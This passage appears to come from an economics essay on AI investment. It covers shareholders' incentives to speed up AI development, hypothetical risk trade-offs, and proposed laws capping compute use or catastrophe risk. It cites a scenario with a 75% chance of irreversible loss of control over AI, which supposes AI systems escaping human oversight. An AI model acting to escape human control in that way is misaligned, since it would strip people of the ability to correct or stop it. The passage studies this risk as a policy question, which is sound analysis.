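Inventors usually keep only a little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies captured about 2% of the benefits of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, investors who care only about profits will fund too little of it, because they ignore benefits to others, such as patients whose lives are saved when a medicine arrives a year sooner. Overpricing could partly correct this, as Dong, Hirshleifer and Teoh suggest for corporate research in general.

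Investors also bear very little of the possible harm. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, however much damage the company does. If AI killed everyone, shareholders would die too, but no single purchase changes that risk enough to affect a buyer's decision.

A hypothetical example shows how far shareholders' interests can differ from the world's. Suppose that getting transformative AI a year sooner is worth $5 trillion to the world, and that hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 trillion, somewhat less than ten years of world output. Hurrying is worthwhile for the world only if it adds less than half a percentage point to the risk. For the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion lab who gain $150 billion from the earlier date, it is worthwhile up to ten percentage points. The shareholders would therefore see two extra percentage points of risk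 as a good bet, even though it would be a very bad one for everyone else.

Gan's scenario suggests how much it matters what a lab does with the time. In it, the chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI is 75% if the leading lab develops it at full speed. The chance falls to 8% if the lab first uses all its computing for safety research and then follows the same path of development. In that case, customers lose about 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

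The same model gives one reason plentiful capital could help safety. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a lab that waits a year can match its original pace of research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety work. Delay without safety research may achieve little, or even add risk, because models already in use stay dangerous for longer. A lab short of money might also cut safety research before it cut the work that brings in customers.

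Faster progress is good if waiting mainly means losing benefits, but bad if each extra month substantially reduces the chance of disaster. People can also disagree about speed for personal reasons. In Chen's model, for example, displaced households may prefer to block AI rather than risk losing their income. A high share price doesn't resolve these questions, because it mostly reflects what shareholders expect to receive.

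### Legal limits on pace

A law that limited the speed of AI development would reduce how much capital can improve capability. Gan analyzes an AI Futures Project proposal that would require labs to use at least 70% of their computing for customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, compared with 50% in Gan's full-speed scenario. By the square-root rule, capability research would run at about a third of its former pace. A lab would need ten times as much computing to restore that pace, so investors could still speed up progress but would have to spend far more.

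Another proposal caps the chance of catastrophe that each company may cause, for example at 1% a month. In Gan's version, a lab that reaches the cap has to slow down and move the computing power this frees up into safety research. Extra money could then bring powerful AI sooner only by making it safer. The rule would depend on outside assessors to measure the risk, which they don't yet know how to do. A limit in one country would also have less effect if investors could fund a lab elsewhere.

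Such laws might cost shareholders less than they fear. At the 12% discount rate used earlier, delaying a distant payoff by a year lowers its present value by about 11%, assuming the payoff stays the same size and no rival gets there first. A law could make up for that loss by making the payoff slightly more likely. In the $50 trillion example, raising the chance of success from 5% to 6% adds more to the share price than a year's delay takes away.
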